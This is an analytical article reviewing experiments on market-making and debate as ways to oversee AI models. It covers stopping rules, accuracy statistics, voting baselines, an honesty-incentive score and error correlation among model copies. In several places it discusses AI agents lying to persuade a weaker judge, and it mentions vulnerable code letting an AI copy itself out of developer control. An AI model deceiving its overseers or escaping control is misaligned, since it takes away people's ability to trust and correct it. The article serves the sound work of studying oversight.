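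The sample prompt is about whether it was morally wrong for a person to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The market-maker model answers 0.0, giving the reason that this is a normal way to clean dishes. The trader's task is then to support or refute this view, whichever moves the number furthest, without making anything up.

The number is already 0.0, so supporting the answer cannot move it. A trader that follows the prompt has to argue that washing the dishes was wrong, perhaps by mentioning that some detergents pollute rivers. The same thing happens whenever the market-maker model is certain. Any change the trader causes then makes either a right answer worse or a wrong answer better. Accuracy therefore rises only if good objections change the market-maker model's answer more often than bad ones do.

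The experiment simplifies Hubinger's proposal a good deal:

| | Hubinger's proposal | Gho and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two, trained against each other | One, with a prompt for each role |
| What the probability predicts | The judge's final opinion | The answer to the question |
| Trader's reward | The size of the change in the prediction | None |
| Market-maker model's penalty | A loss for predicting the judge badly | None |
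| Protection against invented evidence | Cross-examination of earlier versions of the trader | An instruction not to make anything up |
| End of a run | The prediction has settled, or a set number of rounds has passed | Three probabilities within 0.2, or ten judgments |

Gho and colleagues did not train any agent for its role, and no agent received money or a score. The trader's prompt describes what a paid trader would want, but the trader faces no consequence for failing to achieve it. The results therefore show how existing models behave when prompted to act like market participants, but not what models would learn to do if their reward depended on how they did in the market, which is the subject of Hubinger's arguments.

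The procedure also uses more computation than a single answer. The shortest run contains three judgments and two arguments, so the model produces five outputs. The longest contains ten judgments and nine arguments.

### Stopping while the answer is still moving

In Hubinger's proposal, a prediction should count as settled only if no single further argument would move it much. Gho and colleagues used a weaker rule, which depends only on how far apart the last three probabilities are.

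Suppose the market-maker model gives 0.35, then 0.45, then 0.54. The lowest and highest differ by 0.19, so the run ends. But the probability is still rising by about 0.1 after each argument, and two more steps of the same size would have taken it to about 0.73. If 0.5 separates the two answers, the model has also just changed its answer from "no" to "yes", and the trader gets no chance to respond.

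The rule can also stop a run just before the answer changes. A run with judgments of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.49 ends with "no", although one more step would probably have produced a "yes". If the judgments move steadily by less than 0.1 per argument, the run will end at the third judgment, however far they might have moved with more arguments.

The opposite problem occurs when a model's judgment keeps changing. If it alternates between 0.35 and 0.60, the gap between consecutive judgments is always 0.25 and the run continues to the limit. The ninth judgment is 0.35 and the tenth is 0.60, so the final answer depends on whether the researchers chose an odd or an even limit.

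It is hard to say whether these cases raised or lowered the reported gains. The researchers could find out by letting the finished runs continue for several more rounds and counting how many answers changed. They could also require the three probabilities to be closer together and on the same side of 0.5, which would make the runs longer but give better grounds for calling an answer stable.

### What "up to 10%" refers to

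The experiment covered 16 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The five GPT models included GPT-4.1, the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano and the openly available GPT-OSS-120B. The work took the equivalent of about 80 hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

Each model answered questions from five test sets covering factual reasoning, ethical judgment and common sense. Two of the sets came from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. Its Commonsense questions are about whether an action was wrong, as in the example with the dishes, and its Justice questions are about whether someone's justification for treating another person a certain way is reasonable. CommonsenseQA 2.0 contains yes-or-no questions that people wrote in a game to trick an AI model.

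Sixteen models and five test sets give 80 results, each of which is the change from the model's first answer to its final one:

| Result | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Largest gain for one model on one test set | +20.08 |
| Qwen family's average on ETHICS Justice | +9.99 |
| Average of all 80 results | about +3.8 |
| GPT family's average on ETHICS Justice, as published | −1.00 |
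| The same average, recalculated from all five GPT models | about −0.31 |
| Largest loss for one model on one test set | −3.46 |

The headline figure of 10% is the average gain for Qwen, 9.99 percentage points, which would take a model from being right 60% of the time to about 70%. The largest single gain was twice as large, but the overall average was less than half as large, so the headline figure overstates the gain a user should expect. In 22 of the 80 cases, the model's final answers were less accurate than its first ones.

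The headline gain comes from ETHICS, a test of moral judgment in which an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the judgment that the test's makers recorded. The gain means that arguing with itself brought the model closer to those people's view. It is little evidence of whether the procedure would help the people with the medical question, who need to find out whether a treatment works.

All the test sets had answer keys, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. If a test set is public, a model may have already seen its questions during training. Begin and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, discuss this problem with TruthfulQA. A model may resist a misleading argument only because it remembers the published answer, and memory wouldn't help it on a question that nobody has answered yet.

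### Smaller gains for stronger models

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two of the strongest models in the experiment, gained little accuracy or lost some. Gho and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which the gain rises with model size and then falls.

Simple arithmetic can produce this shape. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Let f be the share of wrong first answers that the procedure corrects, and k the share of right ones that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

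f(1 − a) − ka.

Suppose a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. These rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on where the model starts:

| First answers right, out of 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.0 | 1.2 | +6.8 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| 95 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

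The model is equally good at judging arguments in every row. It gains less at the bottom of the table because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it might change to wrong ones. At these rates, the procedure lowers accuracy once the first answers are more than about 91% accurate. The largest gain in the experiment, 20.08 points, was possible only because that model initially got at least a fifth of the questions wrong.

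Very weak models may gain little for a different reason. A model that cannot tell a good objection from a bad one will abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate. If it starts at 60% accuracy on 100 questions and abandons one in five of each, it corrects 8 answers and spoils 12, so its accuracy falls by 4 points. Models of middling ability would then gain the most, because they can recognise a good objection and still make plenty of mistakes.

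This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require f and k for each model. A change of +2 can mean that the procedure corrected two answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20 and spoiled 18. The difference would matter to an overseer, because in the second case the procedure introduces 18 new errors.

Model size is also hard to measure in the GPT family. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the GPT-4.1 models, so any plot of them by size relies on estimates. GPT-OSS-120B has about 117 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 5 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, so it could reasonably count as large or small. With only five GPT models, moving one or two along the size axis could change the shape of the curve.

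The pattern is therefore weak evidence for a general rule about size. It does suggest that the test questions were too easy for the strongest models, which would be a bigger problem with 2026 models. A useful test of those models would need questions they often get wrong.

### No error bars

Gho and colleagues give no error bars, so readers cannot tell which of the 80 changes are larger than chance would produce. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the procedure turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on a share d of n questions. If it has no real effect on accuracy, the measured change will still vary with a standard error of about

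√(d/n).

If the test has 500 questions and the procedure changes whether the answer is correct on one in five of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.2/500) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A change would then have to exceed about 3.9 points in either direction to pass the usual 95% test. The largest loss, 3.46 points, and a gain equal to the overall average are both below that threshold and could be due to chance, but a gain of 20 points is well above it. With 2,000 questions, the threshold falls to about 2 points.

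The overall direction of the results is more certain than most of the individual figures. If gains and losses were equally likely and all 80 results were independent, 22 or fewer losses would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. But the results are not independent, because the models answered the same questions and many of the models are closely related. A set of questions that happened to suit the procedure would raise the figures for many models at once. The evidence for some average gain is still fairly good, but weaker than that calculation implies.

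The largest gains are the most likely to be overstated, because the best of 80 noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. The same applies to the best family average. A repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gain for the Qwen family on ETHICS Justice, even if the procedure does help those models.

One of the published averages also appears to be wrong. The GPT family's published average change on ETHICS Justice is −1.00, but the five individual results average about −0.31. The published figure matches only without GPT-4.1-nano, which gained roughly 2.5 points. The omission was probably accidental, since it makes the procedure look worse. It has little effect on the overall picture, but it exaggerates the contrast between the GPT and Qwen families.

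### The claimed lead over debate

Gho and colleagues also claim that their procedure beat debate by up to 8%, but they give no table for this comparison. Like the 10%, the 8% is the best case, and without the other cases a reader cannot tell how often debate did better.

The market procedure's 8-point lead over debate is surprisingly large. If the procedure made its average gain of 3.8 points in that case, debate must have scored about 4 points below the model's first answer. The procedure may have gained more than average there, but part of the lead could also come from a version of debate that made the model less accurate.

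In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish two procedures that researchers call "debate". In the first, a judge decides between arguments, and in the second, several models discuss a question and then vote. Irving and colleagues proposed the first for oversight, while the second is mainly a way to get better answers from a group of models. A method that outperforms one would not necessarily outperform the other.

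However, a later study by Begin and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that discussion was more accurate than an LMSR market (74.0% versus 67.6%) in a group of nine honest agents and one dishonest one. The error margins overlap slightly, and a market in which ten agents buy shares is a different mechanism from two prompts that exchange arguments. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that markets are generally better than debate.

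A fair comparison would give both procedures the same models, questions and number of words, and would report every result with its margin of error. It would also record how often each procedure changes a right answer to a wrong one, since two methods with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes.

### Tests with newer models

No other group appears to have published a replication of the experiment, and no one seems to have published a test of the two-model procedure with the leading models of 2026. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) also uses language models as traders, but its market has a different design. Three traders receive different private information about a question, such as whether a product's sales will exceed a million in certain countries, and then trade shares in the possible answers. This tests whether prices can combine facts that different agents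 hold, whereas Gho and colleagues gave the same question to two agents running the same model.

The closest evidence from newer models comes from debate. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose solutions to 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its solution without a critic.

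They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A judge that simply approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much the score changed when they added the critic:

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
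| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt, which suggests that prompt wording can account for half of a gain. Gho and colleagues' results may be just as sensitive to their prompts.

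Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this also holds for market making, one argument might achieve most of what a run of ten judgments does, with much less computation. Gho and colleagues' procedure always asks for at least two arguments, so it would be worth measuring accuracy after each one.

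Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising a right solution. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

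Their finding nevertheless bears on Gho and colleagues' choice to have one model play both roles. The trader may detect an error that the first answer overlooked, but it has no knowledge that the market-maker lacks. Pairing a strong trader with a weaker market-maker might produce larger gains, and it would better match the situation of an overseer who knows less than the AI agents.

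## Did the market cause the gains, and do they show oversight?

In the experiment by Gho and colleagues, the longest runs use 19 model calls, while the baseline uses one. Extra calls can raise accuracy even without a market. A fair test would give the same computation to simpler methods, such as asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer, or asking it to revise its own answer. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the average gain of 3.8 percentage points came from the trader's arguments.

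### What repetition can do by itself

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with some randomness. On 70 of them it is right 80% of the time, and on the other 30 only 20% of the time. If it answers each question once, it gets about 62 right. Taking the majority of 19 answers to each question raises that to about 70 without any new information, because the majority is almost always the answer the model gives more often.

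Market making uses only the last judgment, but its stopping rule could have an effect similar to taking a vote. If the trader's arguments had no influence and each judgment were a fresh attempt with a probability close to 0 or 1, the run would continue until three judgments in a row agreed, or until the tenth. On a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, the final answer would then be right about 96% of the time. Over the 100 questions, accuracy would rise from 62% to about 68%.

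The true effect is probably smaller, because the market-maker model reads the growing list of arguments and so its real judgments are not independent. The researchers could measure the effect by keeping the stopping rule and replacing each argument with one about a different question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used this kind of control for debate in *The Cost of Consensus*, where agents were shown other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. They warn that such reasoning may still help a little, for instance by showing a useful method of calculation.

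### Voting against debate

Researchers have tested debate against voting much more thoroughly than they have tested market making. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares a vote on first answers with a kind of debate in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Each group had five agents, and the seven test sets covered arithmetic, mathematical word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgments about which of two texts was more helpful or less harmful.

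The researchers tried nine debate formats, combining three ways for agents to communicate with three lengths of debate. The table shows average accuracy across the test sets, using the best debate format for each model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Best debate format | 73.77% | 69.90% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.91% | 72.42% |

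The vote won with less computation, since it needed only five answers, while five agents that revise their answers twice produce 15. But for Qwen, the vote's entire advantage came from the arithmetic test, where it scored 99% and the best debate format scored 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate format 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points without arithmetic.

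The comparison also depends on how researchers extract the final answer from a model's text. On the word problems, Qwen's vote beat a two-round debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. When Choi and colleagues used an older extraction method that misread some correct answers, the debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Researchers testing market making should therefore extract answers the same way for every method.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of answers more closely. Using 23 openly available models, they compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine separate answers. Average accuracy on four tests was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. Debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as much in total because the agents read each other's answers. Market making adds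 processing in a similar way, since the market-maker model rereads the earlier arguments.

Debate does sometimes beat majority voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten calls to infer unstated product attributes, and debate scored 87.91%, a majority vote 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found that debate did slightly better than voting on average. These margins are small, and none of the studies tested market making. But the studies show that a gain over a single answer is weak evidence that exchanging arguments helps.

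### Why debate might not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. Each agent holds a number for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's number. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for each agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

Let α be an agent's number for the correct answer and S the sum of its numbers, so it answers correctly with probability p = α/S. If n agents all have the same p, then np of them will be right on average. The agent's expected probability after the round is

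(α + np)/(S + n) = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

For example, five agents might each start with 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so p = 0.6. On average, three agents answer correctly, which gives (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 0.6 again. If four are right, the probability rises to 0.67, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.53. This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

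The result assumes that the agents are identical, see all the answers and count them without weighing the reasons behind them. It also holds for an agent that sees only its own earlier answers, so the model predicts no average gain from self-revision either. The result applies only to the accuracy of individual agents, and a final vote can still be more accurate than they are.

The measurements fit the theory only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over the rounds, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% between the first and fifth rounds. If the agents merely counted answers, we would not expect their accuracy to fall steadily.

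Market making also violates the theorem's main assumption, because the market-maker model is supposed to weigh an argument instead of counting votes. Choi and colleagues leave turn-by-turn debates to later work. So the theorem doesn't show that market making can't help. But accuracy will rise on average only if something moves the model towards the truth more than away from it.

Later papers on debate between agents suggest what might raise accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy can drift upwards if agents state their confidence and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result if training makes agents better at criticising what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory, in which a single good answer in the group raises the expected accuracy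 of the next round.

Gho and colleagues' market-maker model outputs a probability, but that helps only if the probability is informative. In the later market experiment by Begin and colleagues, agents usually gave their confidence as 90% to 100%, regardless of how accurate they were. Gho and colleagues also did not train their models to judge arguments.

### Logic puzzles, where argument seems to help

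*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found much larger gains on puzzles in which agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents first proposed a complete solution, then discussed one player at a time and reconsidered that player's role, and finally voted on every role.

| Players in the puzzle | Solved before debate | Solved after debate |
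|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.33% | 69.33% |
| 6 | 6.00% | 46.67% |
| 8 | 3.33% | 36.00% |

The figures before debate already include a vote, so voting among the original proposals cannot explain the gains. Debate may suit these puzzles because an agent can check whether a proposed role contradicts a player's statement. It may have no way to check a claim about an obscure fact.

But the debate used far more computation than the initial vote. In an eight-player puzzle, each of three agents takes one turn to argue about each player and another to reconsider, for a total of 48 turns. Wu and colleagues did not compare the debate with repeated proposals given the same amount of computation. When the agents reached no consensus on a player's role, a separate model, such as GPT-5, decided it, which may also have contributed to the gains.

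The improvement looks especially large because a solution counts only if every role is right. If errors on different players were independent, raising accuracy from 65% to 88% per player would raise the share of solved eight-player puzzles from 3% to 36%. Sampling many proposals and voting on each role might produce some of this gain.

The agents' starting accuracy predicted their final accuracy far better than the length of the debate, which had no significant effect. When most of the group was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, but in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. This is a concern for oversight, where the weaker model must recognise a good objection.

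### Revising an answer without a trader

Begin and colleagues tested whether a model improves when it simply reconsiders its answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers for three rounds, in five runs of 50 questions. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on TruthfulQA and by 12.4 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Self-revision did not raise accuracy, which suggests that iteration alone does not explain the gains from market making. The trader's arguments or the stopping rule may matter. But this evidence is limited because the experiments used different models and instructions, and because self-revision ran for a fixed three rounds while market making stopped when the probabilities were close together.

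The most similar model in Gho and colleagues' experiment, Llama 8B, lost 0.6 points on TruthfulQA and 0.4 points on average across the five tests. Qwen models gained the most, including 13.67 points for the 8B version on TruthfulQA. Repeating the self-revision test with those Qwen models would make its result more informative.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Begin and colleagues give no error margin for it, and the starting accuracy of 76.4% is well above the 70.2% they report elsewhere in the paper for a standalone agent. Measured from 70.2%, the fall would be only three percentage points.

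Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of a model revise their own answers separately and then vote. With Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models, this matched or beat debate, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The vote may have corrected errors that the revisions introduced, so this result is compatible with the loss that Begin and colleagues found. A test of market making should therefore include self-revision both with and without a vote.

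### Accuracy can rise without oversight

Even if the market did cause the gains, higher accuracy would not show that the procedure can control an agent that wants to deceive its overseer. Suppose a judge who is right 60% of the time alone starts believing whatever an AI agent says, and the agent happens to be right 90% of the time. The judge's accuracy rises to 90%, but the judge would believe the agent just as readily if it lied.

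Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that detects this problem. They run an oversight procedure twice on a question, once with an agent that argues for the true answer and once with an agent that argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

ASD = ln(p_T) − ln(p_F).

p_T is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, then ln p_T − ln p_F is about 0.29, and an agent that wants the judge to agree with it does better by arguing for the true answer.

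A judge who believes everything has p_T = p_F = 1, so the difference is zero. If the same judge worked alone and gave every true answer a probability of 0.6, the difference would be ln(0.6) − ln(0.4), or 0.41. Trusting the agent therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 90% but removes the small incentive for honesty that the judge's own knowledge provided.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, which equals 2(p_T − p_F) and ranges from −2 to 2.

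| Procedure | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The judge works alone | 1.235 |
| The judge reads one argument | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can question the agent | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate gave agents the strongest incentive to be truthful, but the judge did only a little better with it than with no agent. In simultaneous debate, both runs produce the same transcript, so the scores can be converted into probabilities. The judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.81 alone and 0.86 after the best debate. These problems were probably too easy for the judge to need much help.

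Consultancy did much worse than either, perhaps because the conversation gave a dishonest agent more chances to mislead the judge. Debates with more persuasive agents had higher score differences, which is encouraging. But the experiment used only one judge and five agent set-ups, and it did not test market making.

### Applying the measure to market making

Because Gho and colleagues let the trader argue in either direction, they did not find out whether a trader that always argued for the false answer would have done as well as one that argued for the true answer. In most of their runs, the trader may have exposed an error because that was the easiest way to move the price.

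The trader's reward in Hubinger's procedure doesn't measure honesty either, since the trader can earn as much for a lie as for the argument that later exposes it. A test should therefore score the probability at the end of the run.

If a trader could argue for only one side throughout, the procedure would become consultancy. One solution is to assign a side to the first trader, then let another copy of the same model argue in either direction until the probability settles. If the market works, the second trader should refute false opening arguments but not true ones.

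For instance, three markets might end with these probabilities:

| What happens in the market | p_T | p_F | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader can persuade the judge of either answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| The judge ignores the trader | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Later arguments expose the false answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

The first and third markets look equally good if the trader always argues for the truth, and their results differ only in the run with a dishonest trader.

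### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive test would use a weak model as both market-maker and judge, and a much stronger model as the trader. The questions should be new, so that neither model can remember the answers, and hard enough that the weak model often fails while the strong one usually succeeds. The researchers would need an answer key, but the only information either model should get from it is the instruction that tells the first trader which side to argue.

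Each comparison would test a different explanation for the gains:

| Method with equal computation | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The weak model answers repeatedly and votes | More attempts are enough |
| The weak model revises its own answer, with and without a vote | Reconsidering is enough |
| The market uses arguments about unrelated questions | The stopping rule or the longer prompt is enough |
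| The strong model argues for an assigned side without a reply | Hearing from a stronger model is enough |
| Two copies of the strong model debate | Any contest between arguments is enough |

Matching computation should account for all the text that the models read and write, not just the number of calls. A call to the strong trader also uses more computation than a call to the weak judge. The researchers should match the average computation used in a market run, since many runs will stop well before the tenth judgment. They should also report the strong model's accuracy on its own, because an overseer could simply accept its answer. That baseline may be more accurate than the market when the model is honest, but its agent score difference is zero.

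The test would need many more questions than the 100 that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used. If exactly one of the two methods is right on one question in five, detecting a true difference of four percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,000 questions. The test would also need several model pairs, because debate results vary so much between them.

If the market beat voting and the unrelated arguments, its gains would have to come from what the traders said. If it also had a higher agent score difference than the judge working alone, it would reward honesty more than the judge's knowledge alone does. If it beat debate too, developers would have a reason to choose it. Since Hubinger's claims are about trained models, the researchers should repeat the test after training both models under the market's rewards.

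A model prompted to lie may be less skilful at it than a future model with its own reason to deceive, so even good results would not guarantee safety. An average can also hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining the lowest score differences as well as the average, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer could let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

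## What happens when many copies of a model trade with one another?

A market of forecasters can beat a single forecaster only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose nine agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, because five or more of them are rarely wrong on the same question. If all nine always give the same answer, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent. In experiments so far, copies of a language model have behaved much more like agents that always agree than like agents with independent errors.

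### Counting independent forecasters

Researchers measure how much two agents' mistakes overlap by marking each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlating the two agents' marks. This error correlation, ρ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they get exactly the same questions wrong.

If an agent is wrong with probability e, the variance of its mark is e(1 − e). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard derivation for a group of N agents in which every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average mark is

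e(1 − e) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

The average of n independent agents would have a variance of e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, the formula gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Dividing the top and bottom by N turns it into 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), so adding agents cannot raise the result above 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.70 the limit is 1.43, and 100 agents reach 1.42.

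The formula describes how much an average varies, so it does not determine how accurate a vote is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all agents copy one shared answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. If ρ is 0.70 and each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority in a very large group is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 79% of the time.

Suppose instead that every copy is right 95% of the time on seven questions in ten and 11% of the time on the other three. Average accuracy is again 70% and ρ is again about 0.70, but a large group will get nearly all the hard questions wrong and stay at 70%. Researchers therefore have to measure the market's accuracy as well as the correlation.

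### Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B

Begin and colleagues measured both in an LMSR market with b = 100, using 50 TruthfulQA questions per trial. Their honest agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, the ten agents traded in random order over three rounds. They saw the current prices before each trade and carried their winnings over to the next question.

The market was right on 67.6% of the questions, while a single agent working alone was right on 70.2%. The error correlation between honest agents was 0.70, and all ten were right together or wrong together far more often than independent agents would be. In a further set of runs, larger markets did no better:

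| Honest agents | Accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% ± 1.7 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% ± 4.0 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% ± 2.8 | 0.66 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% ± 5.8 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% ± 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.48 |

Begin and colleagues conclude that the market fails to match a single agent, but the evidence that it does worse is weak. The 67.6% figure has a margin of 5.2 points, and a third set of runs with ten honest agents scored 70.4%. The paper also gives 67.6%, with the same margin, for a market of nine honest agents and one malicious one, so one of the two labels may be a mistake. Each market figure rests on 250 answers, which is too few to rule out a gain of two or three points but enough to rule out anything near the 90% that ten independent agents of this quality would reach.

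The paper shows the overlap in errors by comparing the agents with ten independent ones that are each wrong 44% of the time, although a lone agent was wrong only 30% of the time. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, but if 44% was the agents' real error rate in the market, they did worse while trading than on their own, and the market was considerably more accurate than its average trader.

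### What the trading rule does to the price

Each agent states an answer and its confidence in it, and a fixed rule turns these into a bet. If the agent's confidence is above the price of its answer, it spends a share of its money equal to the difference, up to 95%.

Suppose every agent has $100 and is 95% confident in its answer, which is typical of these overconfident models. The first agent spends $45 when the price is 0.50 and moves it to 0.68. Each later agent that agrees spends less, and after nine have traded the price is 0.89. If the tenth prefers the other answer, which is priced at 0.11, it spends $84 and raises that price to 0.62, so one dissenter outweighs nine agents with the same confidence and starting money.

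Any of the nine can reverse this with a single trade in the next round, and the dissenter has only $16 left. But the example shows that under this heuristic rule, the price depends on the order of trading and on who still has money, as well as on what the agents believe. Begin and colleagues did not report the result of a simple majority vote among the same ten agents, which would show how much of the disappointing result comes from shared errors and how much from the way the agents bet.

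The paper notes that nobody has derived the effective number of forecasters from LMSR prices. That number describes whether answers are right or wrong, whereas a price also reflects traders' confidence and wealth. The paper uses the number as an approximation and says that it tracks market accuracy, but both stayed almost flat from 5 to 40 agents, so the results are a weak test of that claim.

The choice of questions also affects how often wrong agents agree. With only two options, any two agents that are wrong must pick the same answer, but with ten they could pick different ones. Models may also have learned the misconceptions in TruthfulQA from the same kind of text.

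### Does preference optimisation make copies agree?

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which developers use pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. They studied a widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by comparing published versions of the same model from before and after DPO. The models included Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and one from a group at Princeton.

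| Model | ρ before DPO | ρ after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

For ten agents, the change in the 70B model would reduce the effective number of forecasters from 1.9 to 1.3.

The Princeton pair shows the largest increase but is the least convincing. Before DPO, that model was right 54.3% of the time on questions where guessing gives 50%. Copies that guess make unrelated errors, so guessing alone would keep their correlation low. Begin and colleagues reply that the two versions differ only in the DPO step. That is good evidence that DPO caused the change, but part of the change may be a shift from guessing to answering consistently. They sensibly base their main estimate on Tulu 3.

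Even the Tulu 3 results don't show what DPO changed. Copies of one model can agree more because they have learned the same misconceptions, or because each gives its most likely answer more consistently. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes answers more consistent. When Begin and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, ρ rose from 0.54 to 0.85 while accuracy stayed at about 70%. If DPO works similarly, it has mostly removed noise, and a vote among copies of the model from before DPO would only recover the answer that a single copy gives after DPO. One could check this by asking both versions each question many times and comparing their most common answers.

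Preference optimisation cannot be the only cause, because a version of Llama without any fine-tuning already had a correlation of 0.36. Preference optimisation also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy by ten points, which an overseer would be unwise to give up for more varied mistakes.

### Mixing models, roles and temperatures

Using different models reduced correlation more than any other remedy. Begin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and three models of similar size, from the Qwen, Mistral and GLM families, answer the questions separately. Correlations between copies of the same model ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, while those between models from different families averaged 0.40. Llama's 0.59 is lower than the 0.70 among agents that could see market prices, so some of the agreement in the market may come from agents following the price.

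At a correlation of ρ = 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, but only if every pair comes from different families. In a team of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, so the average correlation would be about 0.49 and the effective number 1.9. The paper gives roughly 2.3 for this mixture, which would require a correlation of only about 0.19 between Llama and Qwen agents. It doesn't report market accuracy for mixed families, so we don't know whether mixing them, the most promising remedy, would produce better answers.

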